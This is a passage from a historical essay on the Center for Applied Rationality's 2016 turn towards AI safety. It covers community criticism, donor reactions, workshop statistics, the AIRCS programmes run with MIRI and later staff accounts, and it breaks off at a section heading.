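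In January, Salamon had claimed almost the opposite, that AI safety work gave CFAR clearer results than its general workshops did. But CFAR could see only whether it had helped research, and the lawyer wanted to know whether a catastrophe had become less likely.

The comparison with other causes supports the lawyer less than it seems to. The global temperature is almost no guide to whether one small charity has done any good, since it would change by nearly the same amount without that charity. General rationality training also gives poor feedback. The_Jaded_One, commenting on Salamon's first post, thought that people neglected thinking skills partly because they get so little feedback from reality on how well they think. The commenter added that one person among seven billion is often better off sharing a group's mistaken beliefs than being right alone.

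FeepingCreature, who enjoyed reading about rationality but didn't aspire to practise it, wanted CFAR to document more cases in which its techniques had helped. Vaniver answered that CFAR did put effort into this but that the results might be hard to convey. Salamon had once described alumni who each mentioned things they had done since the workshop but said they didn't know whether it had played a part. Over many such conversations, the pattern seemed obvious. An outsider can't check such an impression, so turning away from AI would not have given CFAR the clear measure of success that the lawyer wanted.

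The lawyer had hoped that learning to think clearly would produce "rationalist tycoons, rationalist Olympians, rationalist professors, rationalist mayors, rationalist DJs", whose visible success would attract money and talent for more of the same. Five years later, the lawyer thought rationality could help young, awkward engineers build a social life and become 10 to 20 per cent more productive. The only other results the lawyer saw were some reasonably happy families, an annual holiday party and "a couple of research institutes" whose success nobody could judge until it was too late.

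Someone undecided about the new focus replied that this understated what had happened. They mentioned startups unrelated to AI, engineers who gave part of their income to charity, and the benefits of CFAR and Yudkowsky's writings to effective altruism. They also mentioned Elon Musk's donation for AI safety research, which CFAR alumni had helped bring about through FLI.

Musk's donation is a good answer to the complaint that nothing had happened, but it counts against the new focus. Tegmark and Tallinn had attended an ordinary workshop, when CFAR was publicly calling itself neutral. So perhaps the largest success CFAR could claim in AI safety came from the kind of event the critics wanted to protect.

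### Four seminars a quarter

When a reader complained that the lawyer had listed the disadvantages of the new focus without weighing them against the benefits, the lawyer replied with an example in which CFAR could run four seminars a quarter, either two for AI researchers and two for the general public, or all four for AI researchers. The lawyer supported the first two AI seminars because they would reduce AI risk, improve morale and let CFAR try its theories on a real problem. But the lawyer thought that replacing the two general seminars with AI seminars would increase AI risk, because CFAR would lose techniques that people interested in other subjects would have invented.

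This is a strong claim. Suppose the general seminars help AI safety only by supplying techniques that improve the AI seminars. For the mixed programme to reduce risk more than an all-AI one, those techniques must improve its two AI seminars by more than a third and fourth AI seminar would have added.

| What the third and fourth AI seminars each achieve | Total for four AI seminars | Improvement needed for the mixed programme to win |
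|---|---|---|
| As much as the first two (1 unit) | 4 units | More than 100% |
| Half as much (0.5 units) | 3 units | More than 50% |
| A fifth as much (0.2 units) | 2.4 units | More than 20% |

If CFAR could fill four AI seminars with equally promising people, replacing two of them with general seminars would be worthwhile only if that more than doubled the value of the other two, which seems unlikely within a quarter. The lawyer's case is stronger if CFAR would soon run out of suitable AI researchers. It is also stronger over a longer period, because CFAR can use a good technique for years, whereas an extra seminar helps only the people who attend. People should therefore favor the extra seminars if they expect dangerous AI soon, and the techniques if they think it is decades away.

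The example also exaggerates what CFAR had announced. The lawyer understood Salamon to mean that CFAR would work exclusively on AI risk, but she had told orthonormal, who feared that the educated public would lose access to the workshops, that they would continue "at least for now". CFAR was probably choosing a position between the two programmes. Still, "at least for now" is a weak guarantee, and an organisation that has to make cuts usually starts with the work furthest from its stated mission.

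In the most thoughtful reply to the lawyer, a commenter argued that CFAR's focus on AI safety had a benefit that counting seminars would miss. If everyone around CFAR knows that everyone else is dedicated to AI safety, and knows that the others know it too, they can make plans that rely on one another. For instance, someone might leave a secure job for a project that needs three people if they were sure the other two wouldn't lose interest. The commenter wrote that "these assumptions shatter" if CFAR keeps presenting itself as roughly neutral. The benefit would be hard to quantify, but the commenter would distrust anyone who was confident that it was small.

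If it makes each AI seminar 20 per cent more valuable, four AI seminars in the middle row of the table would be worth 3.6 units instead of 3, and the general seminars would have to improve the other two by more than 80 per cent. Even a moderate benefit would therefore seriously weaken the lawyer's case.

But it is unclear why all of CFAR must focus on AI for people to trust one another. Participants in an AI seminar already know why the others have come, and the lawyer was happy to keep those seminars. The argument is stronger for CFAR's staff, who could plan more easily and turn down distractions if they agreed on the organisation's purpose.

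Commenters on the first post also argued about leadership. James Miller compared humanity to people walking towards a minefield. Many of them don't believe it is there, and each gains a little by pushing the group forward faster. He wanted a leader whom many rationalists would make sacrifices for, and suggested Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander or the investor Peter Thiel. Alex Mennen replied that a single leader's mistakes would do more harm and that LessWrong already had a reputation as a personality cult. His comment had 15 points in the early copy of the thread and Miller's had 3, so the readers who voted seem to have had little interest in following a leader.

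John Maxwell, who sided with Mennen, thought hierarchy helps people coordinate but makes them less creative. He favoured looking for ideas first and organising more tightly once it was obvious what to do. By the same reasoning, a shared commitment to AI safety is most valuable when people have a plan to carry out. Salamon herself said nobody had one yet, so the field was still at the stage where variety helps.

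The commenter who defended coordination said another benefit was that some people might take AI safety more seriously if they saw that CFAR cared enough about it to give up its neutrality. This is probably true, but it fits poorly with Brier boosting, because those people would be following CFAR's example rather than its reasoning.

The lawyer ended the exchange by admitting, with some irony, that a lawyer working on homelessness would naturally prefer a general CFAR, and that mathematicians and engineers who had spent years on AI would prefer a specialised one. The lawyer attributed the disagreement to "differences in personal identity" and saw no good way to resolve it. The lawyer gave up too early, because they also disagreed about how soon AI would become dangerous and how many suitable researchers CFAR could find, and people can look for evidence about both.

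### One organisation or two?

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician involved in effective altruism, thought that AI safety was important and that collective epistemology mattered for it, but that CFAR should not make AI safety its explicit aim. He suspected that he could follow parts of the new mission statement only because he had talked with Salamon before.

He feared that people would feel more pressure under an AI safety organisation to accept the community's view of AI instead of thinking for themselves. If good thinking was what the field lacked, this pressure would harm what CFAR was trying to supply. He would have much preferred a CFAR that promoted rationality in general and had AI safety as one of its projects, even if its activities over the next few months had been almost the same.

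Cotton-Barratt cared about the label because he thought that doing rationality for its own sake required two things. The people doing it must have that goal, which he trusted CFAR to manage, and outsiders must be able to see that they have it. If an AI safety organisation runs a general workshop, people may suspect an underlying agenda and stay away, even if the instructors are sincere.

His first suggestion was therefore to have two organisations, as when Open Philanthropy split off from GiveWell and GiveWell continued its own work. A new organisation could work on better thinking about AI, while CFAR continued as before and kept its name, which he thought was worth more to the general organisation.

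Salamon found the idea interesting but guessed that there was not enough money and "staff firepower" to run a good separate rationality organisation in CFAR's place. Cotton-Barratt guessed the opposite, though he was pretty uncertain. Even if it was a close call in 2016, he did not think it would still be one in a few years, and he thought splitting might be easier early than late.

Salamon was probably right that staffing was an obstacle to splitting CFAR, given Open Philanthropy's low opinion of its management. A split would have required two boards and two sets of accounts when CFAR was struggling to maintain one of each. The comparison with GiveWell also makes the plan look better than it was, because Open Philanthropy had the backing of a very wealthy foundation, Good Ventures, from the start. Money was less clearly an obstacle, since nobody had asked the large funders whether they would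 pay for both organisations.

The lawyer also wanted a separation, believing there was an "anti-synergy" between developing rationality and teaching AI researchers. The commenter who had argued for coordination had no objection, and thought CFAR would probably try to help anyone worried enough about the lack of a neutral organisation to start one, but did not claim to know CFAR's own position. The closest thing planned was Galef's Convergence, which would have no opinions on AI.

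Cotton-Barratt became somewhat more supportive after Salamon's third post, which he thought made a good case that an official view on AI had real benefits. He still wanted CFAR to keep its "organisational identity" small, because an organisation with fewer official opinions to defend finds it easier to give participants information that counts against those opinions. He remained unsure whether two organisations would be better.

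### Donors

At least two donors said they would stop giving, or probably would. The lawyer expected to end "modest annual donations". The other had also given modestly, partly because they had lacked money until recently and partly because they doubted CFAR's neutrality. This donor was against giving CFAR "even 1 cent" now that it had "come out of the closet on the issue", but promised that if somebody started a cause-neutral institute, they would fund it more generously than they had funded CFAR.

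Another donor liked the third post and planned to keep giving. Someone who planned to give to MIRI that year asked whether Salamon's coming posts might persuade people like them to choose CFAR instead. Salamon replied that both were "very good buys this year" and that it would be best for each to get some money, though the case for MIRI was probably more straightforward. The exchange suggests that the new focus allowed CFAR to appeal directly to AI safety donors, but also meant competing for them with MIRI, the organisation it was closest to.

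The reactions of these few people don't show whether CFAR gained or lost donors overall. Losing small donors would have hurt CFAR much less after the Open Philanthropy grant than before it. If fifty people who each gave $1,000 a year had left, CFAR would have lost $50,000 a year, less than a tenth of what the grant provided in its first year.

The loss may have mattered more because it left CFAR with fewer donors likely to object. Donors who cared about general rationality had a reason to complain if CFAR neglected it, and CFAR had a reason to listen. After they left, more of CFAR's money came from people who already agreed with it about AI.

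### Ozy's comparison

To consider the decision without AI, the blogger Ozy imagined that GiveWell had spun off a rationality organisation that later decided to concentrate on deworming, the treatment of children for intestinal worms. A reader who thinks AI safety is obviously urgent may see nothing wrong with CFAR's decision but feel differently about the same choice made for a cause they don't put first. Ozy also argued that if AI safety had already been CFAR's goal, it was better for CFAR to be honest about it.

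The LessWrong user who had talked to Salamon about her reasons gave two answers. One was that it was hard to imagine deworming being both the most important cause and urgent in the way AI was. This answer rather defeats the purpose of the comparison, which was to find out how the decision looked to people who didn't share that opinion of AI.

The other answer was better. This user believed that Salamon had started with a cause, whereas Ozy's imaginary organisation starts out neutral and then picks one. In this account, she wanted to help the world, concluded that AI might well wipe out humanity and that almost nobody was working on the problem, and then found it too confusing for existing ways of thinking. LessWrong and the early rationality projects had not solved this, so she helped create CFAR to do so. In this user's words, "the future is on fire and it needs putting out". She also sincerely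 believed that rationality was good for the world in general. When CFAR's general courses did not produce thinking good enough for AI, it tried AI workshops, and when those also fell short, it changed the focus of the whole organisation.

The user labelled parts of this as speculation and did not claim to know how the rest of the staff thought, so it is weaker evidence than Salamon's own account. It is consistent with her admission that Smith and Galef had joined to build something neutral. The user attributed their misunderstanding to poor communication and "plausibly" to some half-conscious scheming.

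The story is only a partial defence of CFAR, though. It makes the 2016 decision look less like a betrayal of the original purpose, but it also makes the earlier promises of neutrality look worse. If Salamon had AI in mind from the first day, the commenter who suspected an "endgame all along" was partly right, at least about her. The same user remembered CFAR's talk at the 2014 effective altruism conference and saw the announcement as refining the plan described there "a step further". Anyone who heard that talk had less reason to be surprised than someone who had come to CFAR to learn to think better and had never been to such a conference.

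The user ended with three beliefs that the decision seemed to depend on. The first was that AI safety urgently needed much better thinking. The second was that people make more progress by specialising and getting into the details, though meeting people with other views is also part of thinking well. The third was that for AI the details mattered more. Someone who rejected the first or third belief would have good reason to side with the lawyer. The user still found it "deeply sad" that CFAR was not a truly neutral organisation that taught people to pursue their own goals, and hoped there would one day be enough resources for one.

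### Beyond LessWrong

The effective altruists who compared charities had no good way to assess what CFAR was now trying to do. A comparison of AI risk charities, posted on the EA Forum on 13 December, linked to Salamon's first post. It relied heavily on the research papers published in 2016, because nobody could measure a change in existential risk directly, as GiveWell can estimate added years of life or an investor can count profits. This is a sensible way to judge a research institute, but it gives little credit to a training organisation that helps somebody else write a better paper.

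Three days later, Zolayvar's *The Center for Applied Rationality has historically had a "cause-neutral" mission* (2016) brought the argument to Arbital, an online discussion platform. Users responded to a claim by agreeing or disagreeing, and Salamon disliked having to answer in that form. Eric Rogstad, one of Arbital's founders, asked whether she often felt that way. He thought a "wrong question" button would be enough if she rarely did, but that Arbital might need a second kind of page for open discussion if it happened a lot. Connor Flexman expected the same problem with any claim that combined a value judgement with many possibilities, such as whether effective altruism should grow.

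Only Timothy Chu discussed the merits of CFAR's decision. He thought a focus on AI risk was worth trying and that the main danger was to CFAR's brand. If the experiment proved toxic, he said, the same people could start a new programme under another name, and the public "may not remember or care that it was the old CFAR folks".

Chu was right that CFAR could reverse the decision more easily than the critics feared, since it could rename or divide its programmes. But his remedy relied on the public forgetting who was behind the new name. That would have broken Salamon's promise, made four days earlier, that CFAR would do nothing that would work less well if people knew the reasoning behind it. It would also have misled people like the May participant, who had wanted to know how separate the organisations were.

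In November 2017, a LessWrong post called "The Craft & The Community—A Post-Mortem & Resurrection" linked back to the announcement. Its title borrows the name of an older series of essays by Yudkowsky on building a community around rationality. The post eventually received 92 points, compared with 51 for Salamon's announcement and 65 for her third post. Scores gathered over several years are a rough guide, but they suggest that LessWrong's readers were still interested in the general project that the critics wanted CFAR to keep.

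## What CFAR did after the decision

In the year after it announced its focus on AI safety, CFAR ran more than twice as many general workshops as it had in 2015. The larger shift towards AI came in February 2018, when CFAR and MIRI began a series of workshops for programmers. In 2018 and 2019 CFAR put about half its workshop time into programmes meant to produce AI safety researchers.

### New leaders

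At the end of 2016, within weeks of the announcement, Galef stepped down as CFAR's president. Salamon took her place, and Michaud replaced Salamon as executive director.

Galef ran the spin-off, which Salamon had mentioned to LessWrong readers in December as Convergence. Salamon described it as a small organisation, initially housed by CFAR, that would arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and like-minded people in fields such as technology and academia. By 1 March 2017 Galef was calling it the Update Project, and its goal was to "help decisionmakers improve the accuracy of their models", especially their models of how to do a lot of good. *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists Open Philanthropy as a funder and quotes Galef as saying the focus had "shifted a bit" since the first plan.

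Galef may have left because of the new focus. She had joined to build a neutral organisation, and Salamon had just admitted mishandling that. But the only other evidence is the timing, and Galef would have been less likely to start her next project under CFAR if she had left in protest. Valentine Smith, who had joined with the same intention, was still a CFAR instructor in January 2018.

Michaud stepped down early in 2018 and, in CFAR's *Fundraising and Leadership Updates*, handed over to Timothy Telleen-Lawton, an early GiveWell employee who had taught at CFAR for more than a year. Salamon stayed on as president and chair of the board. Michaud also reported that individual donors had just given $768,000 in the most successful fundraiser in CFAR's history, so CFAR evidently still had enough donors a year after a few had threatened to leave over AI safety.

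### A year of general workshops

CFAR spent the first half of 2017 on its introductory course. It ran five mainline workshops between February and May, partly to give about a dozen trainee instructors practice. CFAR (2017) told its alumni that these workshops averaged 23.3 participants, about three fewer than usual, and that filling so many seats in a short time was hard. In June the trainees ran a workshop for 18 people in Seattle by themselves, and also handled the publicity and logistics. Salamon and a colleague attended as participants because they were the only people at CFAR who had never taken the course.

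CFAR ran three more mainline workshops in October, two in Prague and one in California. This brought the year's total to nine, as many as in 2014, its busiest earlier year. The *Timeline* lists eight because it includes two advanced workshops and omits the three in October. In its retrospective, CFAR reported 275 new alumni, up from 167 in 2016. Michaud called this a 61 per cent increase, but by his figures it was 65 per cent.

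CFAR also ran the two advanced workshops for alumni, a three-day workshop for 14 people going to an effective altruism conference, and its yearly reunion. It helped with the summer camps for teenagers.

CFAR's main AI programme that year was the AI Summer Fellows Program, which took up most of September. CFAR had run the two earlier editions at MIRI's request. This time MIRI did not need CFAR to run one, but CFAR did so anyway to practise helping people work on AI risk. Because no client had asked for it, the course is good evidence that CFAR meant what it had announced. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists the programme among MIRI's own activities, run "with CFAR", so MIRI was still involved to some degree.

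In November CFAR's staff spent five days with several MIRI researchers to compare what the two groups knew about rational decisions. MIRI was studying mathematical models of agents, while CFAR watched how people used its techniques. Duncan Sabien, CFAR's curriculum director, noticed that the two groups shared a problem. MIRI wanted to know how much freedom a superintelligent AI should have when it disagrees with its makers. CFAR's participants faced a milder version whenever they had promised themselves to do something and later, knowing more, no longer wanted to.

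CFAR did not publish the share of its 2017 work that went to AI, but the list of events allows a rough estimate. If each introductory and advanced workshop lasted four and a half days, CFAR held about 75 days of events, excluding the teenagers' camps. The fellows programme took up 14 of those days, or 19 per cent. Adding the five days with MIRI brings the share to about 25 per cent.

This is low for an organisation whose explicit aim was AI safety, but it broke no promise. Salamon had said the general workshops would continue, and CFAR needed instructors whatever it taught. CFAR was also planning to change the balance. Under the retrospective, Salamon told donors that CFAR's good work grew almost in proportion to the number of programmes it could offer free, because those could "target high-impact AI stuff".

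The 2018 budget therefore included fewer mainline workshops. One reader found this strange because people would pay $4,000 each to attend, and thought fees would let CFAR grow far more than donations could. Someone else replied that relying on fees would push CFAR towards marketing and rich clients, and away from the people it most needed to teach.

In December 2015 CFAR proposed funding itself from fees, but by 2019 it relied mostly on grants. CFAR (2019) reported in its financial overview that workshops brought in 16 per cent of its income that year up to 1 December, and grants the other 84 per cent. In 2015 workshops and MIRI's fee had together covered almost half of its running costs.

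### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

CFAR ran two workshops called "Rationality and AI Risk for Programmers" early in 2018, according to its *May Newsletter* to alumni. These were almost certainly the first in the series that CFAR and MIRI soon called AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS). The two organisations held eight AIRCS workshops in 2018 and eight more in 2019.

MIRI had decided that its research could now use many more mathematicians and engineers, and had made preparing for rapid growth a top priority. CFAR's staff wrote in the *January Newsletter* (2019) that they also hoped to build a community of computer scientists who understood the risk from AI, whether or not those people joined MIRI, and to learn how to think and talk about AI safety themselves.

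Most participants were programmers, but mathematicians, physicists and others with strong technical skills could also attend. According to MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists*, the organisers looked largely in communities whose way of thinking seemed to suit the problem, such as functional programming, a style of building programs from mathematical functions. Applicants did not need to know anything about AI risk or rationality beforehand.

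The workshops lasted four to five days. In the spring of 2018 CFAR bought a former bed-and-breakfast in Bodega Bay, two hours' drive from Berkeley, using $800,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative as the down payment. It could hold workshops there from that summer. Participants spent the mornings and afternoons on talks, classes, discussions and walks, with frequent breaks to enjoy the sun or nap. In the evenings they played games, went on a night hike or kept talking.

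About half the teaching was rationality training. The rest was about AI, including how to forecast its progress, what various researchers thought the technical problems were, and what research might help. The organisers also taught approaches from outside MIRI, among them Paul Christiano's proposal for building a powerful AI in small steps, each of which people could supervise. A CFAR staff member said participants also discussed how to keep the thought of such enormous stakes from overwhelming their good sense.

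Unlike people at mainline workshops, AIRCS participants paid nothing, not even for flights from other continents. MIRI reimbursed CFAR for at least part of the cost. At the start of December 2019, CFAR expected about $215,000 from MIRI for these workshops and the summer fellows course. In February 2019, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $2,652,500 over two years, and MIRI planned to spend some of it on "computer scientist workshops" (Open Philanthropy, 2019). Open Philanthropy was therefore probably still helping to pay for CFAR's AI teaching when it decided to end its general support for CFAR.

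Combining a course with recruitment could cause awkward moments. Arthur Milchior, who had come hoping for a job, describes one in *AIRCS Workshop*. Around the fire on the last night, a MIRI recruiter said he loved recruiting because he met such interesting people, though they were hard to find. Milchior had not yet heard whether MIRI wanted him. A staff member later replied, correctly, that the workshop was not entirely a recruiting programme for MIRI.

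#### Jobs credited to the workshops

MIRI (2019) told its donors that its new hires and people on job trials typically came from AIRCS. CFAR published two counts of the results that year:

| | August 2019 | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| What CFAR counted | New full-time jobs in AI safety | Jobs and internships in technical safety research |
| Number of alumni | 8 | 12 |
| Cases credited to AIRCS | "Roughly half" | 9 |
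| Standard for credit | A substantial role, according to the alumni | A "non-trivial causal role", according to CFAR |

The number of credited cases seems to have doubled in four months, but much of the increase may come from the looser standard and counting internships. According to CFAR's progress report (2019), which gives the December figures, MIRI had hired six of the alumni. Others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research group Ought, and OpenAI's alignment team. Three of the 12 had already left those positions and were not working as alignment researchers.

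A typical workshop had about 15 participants, so the sixteen workshops offered around 240 places. The twelve jobs or internships amount to one for every 20 places, and MIRI's six hires to one for every 40. Well under 1 per cent of CFAR's alumni in general had joined MIRI by 2017, which is a much lower rate. But CFAR and MIRI had picked the participants in these workshops for their technical skill, and some came more than once, so the two rates cannot be used to compare the quality of the teaching.

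CFAR also looked for its alumni among the 66 technical researchers at MIRI, FHI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. It found that 38 had attended some kind of workshop, and thought workshops had played a non-trivial part in the careers of at least 15. CFAR acknowledged that this was uncertain, since neither it nor the alumni could say with much confidence what would have happened otherwise. It also advised donors who thought little of MIRI's research to lower their estimate of CFAR's impact, because MIRI had benefited most.

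### How much of the work was for AI safety?

CFAR mentioned the following programmes in its newsletters and reports. The counts of mainline workshops for 2018 and 2019 are minimums, because CFAR published no full list for those years.

| Programme | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainline workshops | 9 | At least 4 | At least 4 |
| Alumni reunions | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Mentor or instructor training | 1 programme for instructors | 2 courses for mentors | 1 year-long programme for instructors |
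| AIRCS workshops | None | 8 | 8 |
| Summer course for AI researchers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

(CFAR's progress report dates the European reunion to 2018, but the newsletter of January 2019 was still advertising it as the first ever, so 2019 is more likely.)

In December 2018, most of CFAR's staff also spent a week near Oxford with researchers from FHI, comparing research plans and practising CFAR's techniques. In January 2019, Eli Tyre, who helped to lead the instructor training, ran an experimental double crux workshop, to which CFAR invited a dozen alumni (CFAR 2019).

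CFAR estimated that AIRCS had taken roughly a third of its staff time since 2018. With the summer courses included, about half its workshop output over two years went on "recruiting and training people for roles in technical safety research". The number of workshop days had stayed about the same since 2017, so the AI programmes had largely replaced other events.

The dates of the events support this estimate. Sixteen AIRCS workshops of four and a half days each total 72 days. The 2018 summer course was scheduled to last 18 days and the 2019 course lasted 14, which brings the total for AI to 104. Eight mainline workshops, also four and a half days each, total 36. CFAR's figure of one half would be right if its other events totaled about 68 days, which is plausible given the reunions, the training courses, the week near Oxford and a two-week camp for teenagers in 2018.

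So the share of workshop time could hardly have been as low as a quarter or as high as three-quarters. What to count as AI work is less clear. Half the teaching at AIRCS was rationality training, so the share would be much smaller if it included only instruction about AI, and larger if it included everything CFAR did for the sake of AI safety, since the general workshops also served that purpose. CFAR (2017) told alumni at the end of that year that "a surprising amount" of its impact had come from helping participants settle their own conflicting views about existential risk. The staff planned to spend four days in January practising this on one another.

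CFAR's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 has no heading for AI. It has one for main workshops, which cost $603,803, and that heading may include AIRCS. CFAR's description of its mission in the same document does not mention AI, only teaching people who show promise in using its tools "to philanthropic ends".

Effective altruists often asked why CFAR still ran general workshops. In December 2019 a staff member answered that without them CFAR would feel "like a table without enough legs". CFAR was developing unusual mental techniques, the staff member said, and needed to try them on many kinds of thoughtful people who would notice if something was a terrible idea. If it tested everything on AI researchers, the techniques might end up suiting only them. The staff member also said that mainline workshops, reunions and alumni events unrelated to AI had taken up about 30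 per cent of staff workshop days over the previous two years.

CFAR chose a mixture of general and AI workshops, with about half on AI. A lawyer on LessWrong had argued for something close to this in 2016, giving the example of two AI seminars out of four, and CFAR seems to have agreed.

CFAR was still bad at explaining its aims three years after Salamon wrote that it had to become intelligible. In the progress report, it admitted that even people who knew it well had "seriously mistaken impressions" of what it was trying to do. CFAR blamed this partly on its name, which led some people to think that it wanted to make the general public more rational. It actually aimed to spread particular habits of thought among a particular set of people, and it was prepared to change its name if nothing else cleared up the confusion.

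### No neutral successor

Nobody seems to have founded the neutral rationality organisation that the critics wanted. The Update Project was for decision-makers and did not offer courses to the public, so it could not replace CFAR's workshops for someone who simply wanted to think better.

In 2019, CFAR spun off the European Summer Program on Rationality as an independent organisation under Jan Kulveit, a researcher at FHI. This was not quite what the critics had wanted, because the programme was a camp for teenagers.

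LessWrong was another candidate. CFAR was its legal home, but the site had its own managers and money. In 2020 it spent $449,672, nearly three-quarters of what CFAR spent on main workshops. The site's stated purpose was to improve people's reasoning in general, but reading and arguing on a website is very different from spending four days with an instructor.

So for most of these years, anyone looking for a general course in rationality could still go to CFAR. The 2019 instructor programme could also have helped someone set up an alternative, as Salamon had suggested in 2016, but CFAR wanted the graduates mainly for its own events. The programme had 20 candidates and included five weekend retreats and practice at five mainline workshops.

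### The end of regular workshops

CFAR expected 2020 to be much like the previous two years. In CFAR's *December Newsletter*, Telleen-Lawton advertised mainline workshops in Bodega Bay for late January and early March. The March workshop would complete the instructor training. MIRI hoped to hold ten AIRCS workshops in 2020, and held at least one before COVID-19 became widespread in California.

CFAR's workshops were unsuited to a pandemic because they put about two dozen people in one house for several days, with shared bedrooms and meals. On 11 June the instructor Adam Scholl announced that the staff were on sabbatical. They were reading, learning and "scheming", and had not decided whether to try online workshops, mentoring by video or helping other organisations.

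The workshops stopped because of the pandemic, but CFAR had other reasons to welcome a break. Staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they were busy for nearly every waking hour. Of the 13 long-term employees who had left CFAR by the end of 2019, five said burnout was a substantial part of the reason. CFAR had already been considering a month's sabbatical after every three months of work. It also had fewer staff than in 2017 and 2018, and enough money for about 12 months, though it preferred to have 18. With more staff and more rest, CFAR might have moved its courses online that spring.

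By late September CFAR was testing a coaching programme for individuals, from which it also hoped to learn about how people make progress. MIRI still had no AIRCS workshops planned in 2023.

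## What those involved said later

In December 2019 CFAR's staff were still explaining why an organisation with such a general name did so much work on AI. In December 2025 Salamon told donors that CFAR no longer chose its work by reasoning backwards from AI safety. Both accounts accompanied fundraisers. CFAR relied in 2019 on donors who worried about AI, so it had a reason to stress what it did for them. By 2025 Salamon was seeking support for a restarted CFAR, which gave her a reason to distinguish it sharply from the old one.

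### The question session of December 2019

CFAR staff answered readers' questions on LessWrong for 24 hours from the morning of 20 December 2019. CFAR's *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* ("ask me anything", 2019) suggested some topics. One was why CFAR did a lot of recruiting and education for AI alignment research, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend, yet "wouldn't be happy doing only that". Another was whether CFAR should take a less general name. The staff mostly spoke for themselves and sometimes gave more than one answer to a question.

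When a reader asked about CFAR's purpose, Salamon's closest description was "Center for Bridging between Common Sense and Singularity Scenarios", the latter being futures in which very advanced AI transforms the world. She thought that taking these scenarios seriously was typically more disorienting than losing a childhood religion. Someone who loses their religion after realising that Jehovah does not explain the fossil record may also conclude, wrongly, that their friends' lives have no meaning. People who start to take AI seriously can similarly throw out common sense that they still need. CFAR would collect the ideas that had helped earlier people through this and pass them on.

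The staff had been joking for months about renaming CFAR "CfBCSSS". One colleague wasn't really joking and wished that CFAR's name better described what it did, but admitted that "CfBCSSS" was far from ideal.

This purpose is close to the one Salamon announced in 2016, but she now said more about helping individuals stay steady while they thought about AI than about how groups form true beliefs.

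CFAR had also moved away from forecasting, although it had named its approach "Brier boosting" after a forecasting score. A staff member agreed that CFAR had mostly stopped teaching people to put explicit probabilities on events and now preferred skills such as coming up with hypotheses, noticing confusion and "not going insane when thinking about x-risk". At least five of the seven core staff had practised making their own probabilities more accurate, but this staff member would rather alignment researchers got better at the other skills. Alyssa Vance had told Salamon much the same about hypotheses in 2016.

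#### Why not only AI?

Adam Scholl, a CFAR instructor, wrote that CFAR was "in the business of helping create scientists, more than the business of doing science". Another reply added that scientists were only part of what CFAR hoped to produce. Several AI safety researchers gave CFAR some credit for their own way of working.

Scholl also described a confusion he met extremely often at the AIRCS workshops for programmers and rarely elsewhere. Participants would ask whether they should replace their main goal in life with a list of "ethical" goals they had recently heard about. He would point to a nearby tree and ask what it meant to call it strong, since that could mean it was unlikely to fall over or that it had strong molecular bonds. Likewise, a goal can be good by society's standards, by your present preferences, or by the preferences you would have after more thought, so you have to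 say which you mean.

Scholl told the story to explain why a workshop for engineers might include something that looked like philosophy. The story also supports running several kinds of workshop, because if he had taught only programmers recruited for AI safety, he might have assumed that everyone shared their confusion. The lawyer on LessWrong had feared roughly this in 2016.

Ben Pace, who had been to CFAR events over several years, asked the most popular question. He guessed that at least a quarter of the people there had not read the Sequences and felt no need to turn their insights into explicit models that others could build on. He thought CFAR had in some ways given up the goals of science for those of a private business, which can create a lot of value without leaving anything in the public record.

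A staff member welcomed the criticism and said CFAR already intended to move in that direction. But this habit was hard to teach to people who came to improve their own lives, because most of the benefit went to the group. The habit was also less useful in a field as young as AI safety, where people often follow "inarticulate hunches".

CFAR set out in 2016 to improve how people think together. Its reply implicitly conceded that, three years later, it found individual techniques easier to teach than the habit of showing one's reasoning so that others can check it.

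#### Salamon's place at MIRI

One reader asked why CFAR shouldn't dissolve, merge "back into (e.g.) MIRI" and use its curriculum to train MIRI's new staff. Salamon's answer to a different question shows that their leadership already overlapped. She had worked on CFAR for about 25 to 60 hours a week since 2012 and was heavily involved in its strategy. She spent most of her other working hours thinking about MIRI and its technical research. MIRI did not employ her, but she sat on its board, helped with its hiring, and talked to researchers who felt stuck.

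As a MIRI board member, Salamon had a formal duty to act in MIRI's interests while she helped decide how much of CFAR's time to spend recruiting for it. CFAR's legal independence is therefore weak evidence that its leaders thought independently, though her role doesn't show that MIRI told CFAR what to do.

Someone called Dan, who had worked at CFAR since 2012, explained why many of the early staff had left. Some had burned out or felt they had learned most of what the job could teach them, and others wanted a life that did not fit with immersive workshops. Some had found other ways of doing good while CFAR "wanted to stay pretty narrowly focused on rationality workshops". He did not blame the turn to AI, but he declined to discuss individuals, so his answer does not establish why Galef left.

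### Salamon's account of the early years

After the pandemic, CFAR did very little in public for several years. It ran four free workshops in the Czech Republic in autumn 2022, then returned in 2025 with a short event at a summer camp. Davis Kingsley writes in *June 2025 Experimental Mini-Workshop* (2025) that the event got the staff "hyped up to do more". CFAR announced two pilot workshops that September. In late December, CFAR (2025) began a series of posts explaining what it had changed its mind about and what it was keeping.

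Salamon wrote the main later account, *What's going on at CFAR? (Updates and Fundraiser)*. She had begun working on AI risk in 2008 because so few people did. She estimated that there were perhaps twenty, doing the work of about five full-time staff, and said they felt cut off from almost everyone else. She wrote that she worked on CFAR from 2012 to 2020, initially at Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion, to provide a community in which people working on AI risk would feel less alienated.

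In 2016 Salamon had written about the neutral organisation that Smith and Galef came to build. Now she described the one she had been building herself, which she said had involved AI from the beginning. Yudkowsky's 2013 remark to Karnofsky that MIRI would hand community growth over to CFAR supports her account, because he made it long before either of them was looking back. The journalist Jennifer Kahn had reported that Salamon volunteered, which differs slightly from acting on Yudkowsky's suggestion, but in both versions the idea arose among people at MIRI.

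In a comment on the post, Leah, who had spent a year as an instructor and developer at CFAR, apparently around 2013, recalled that some colleagues were clearly there because they saw it as their best way to reduce existential risk. She wasn't, so existential risk had much less influence on how she saw the curriculum and the participants. She used to tell people that she taught "defensive driving for your brain". Two instructors at the same early CFAR workshop could therefore see it differently, one as quite general and the other as a contribution to AI safety.

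#### Who gave the money

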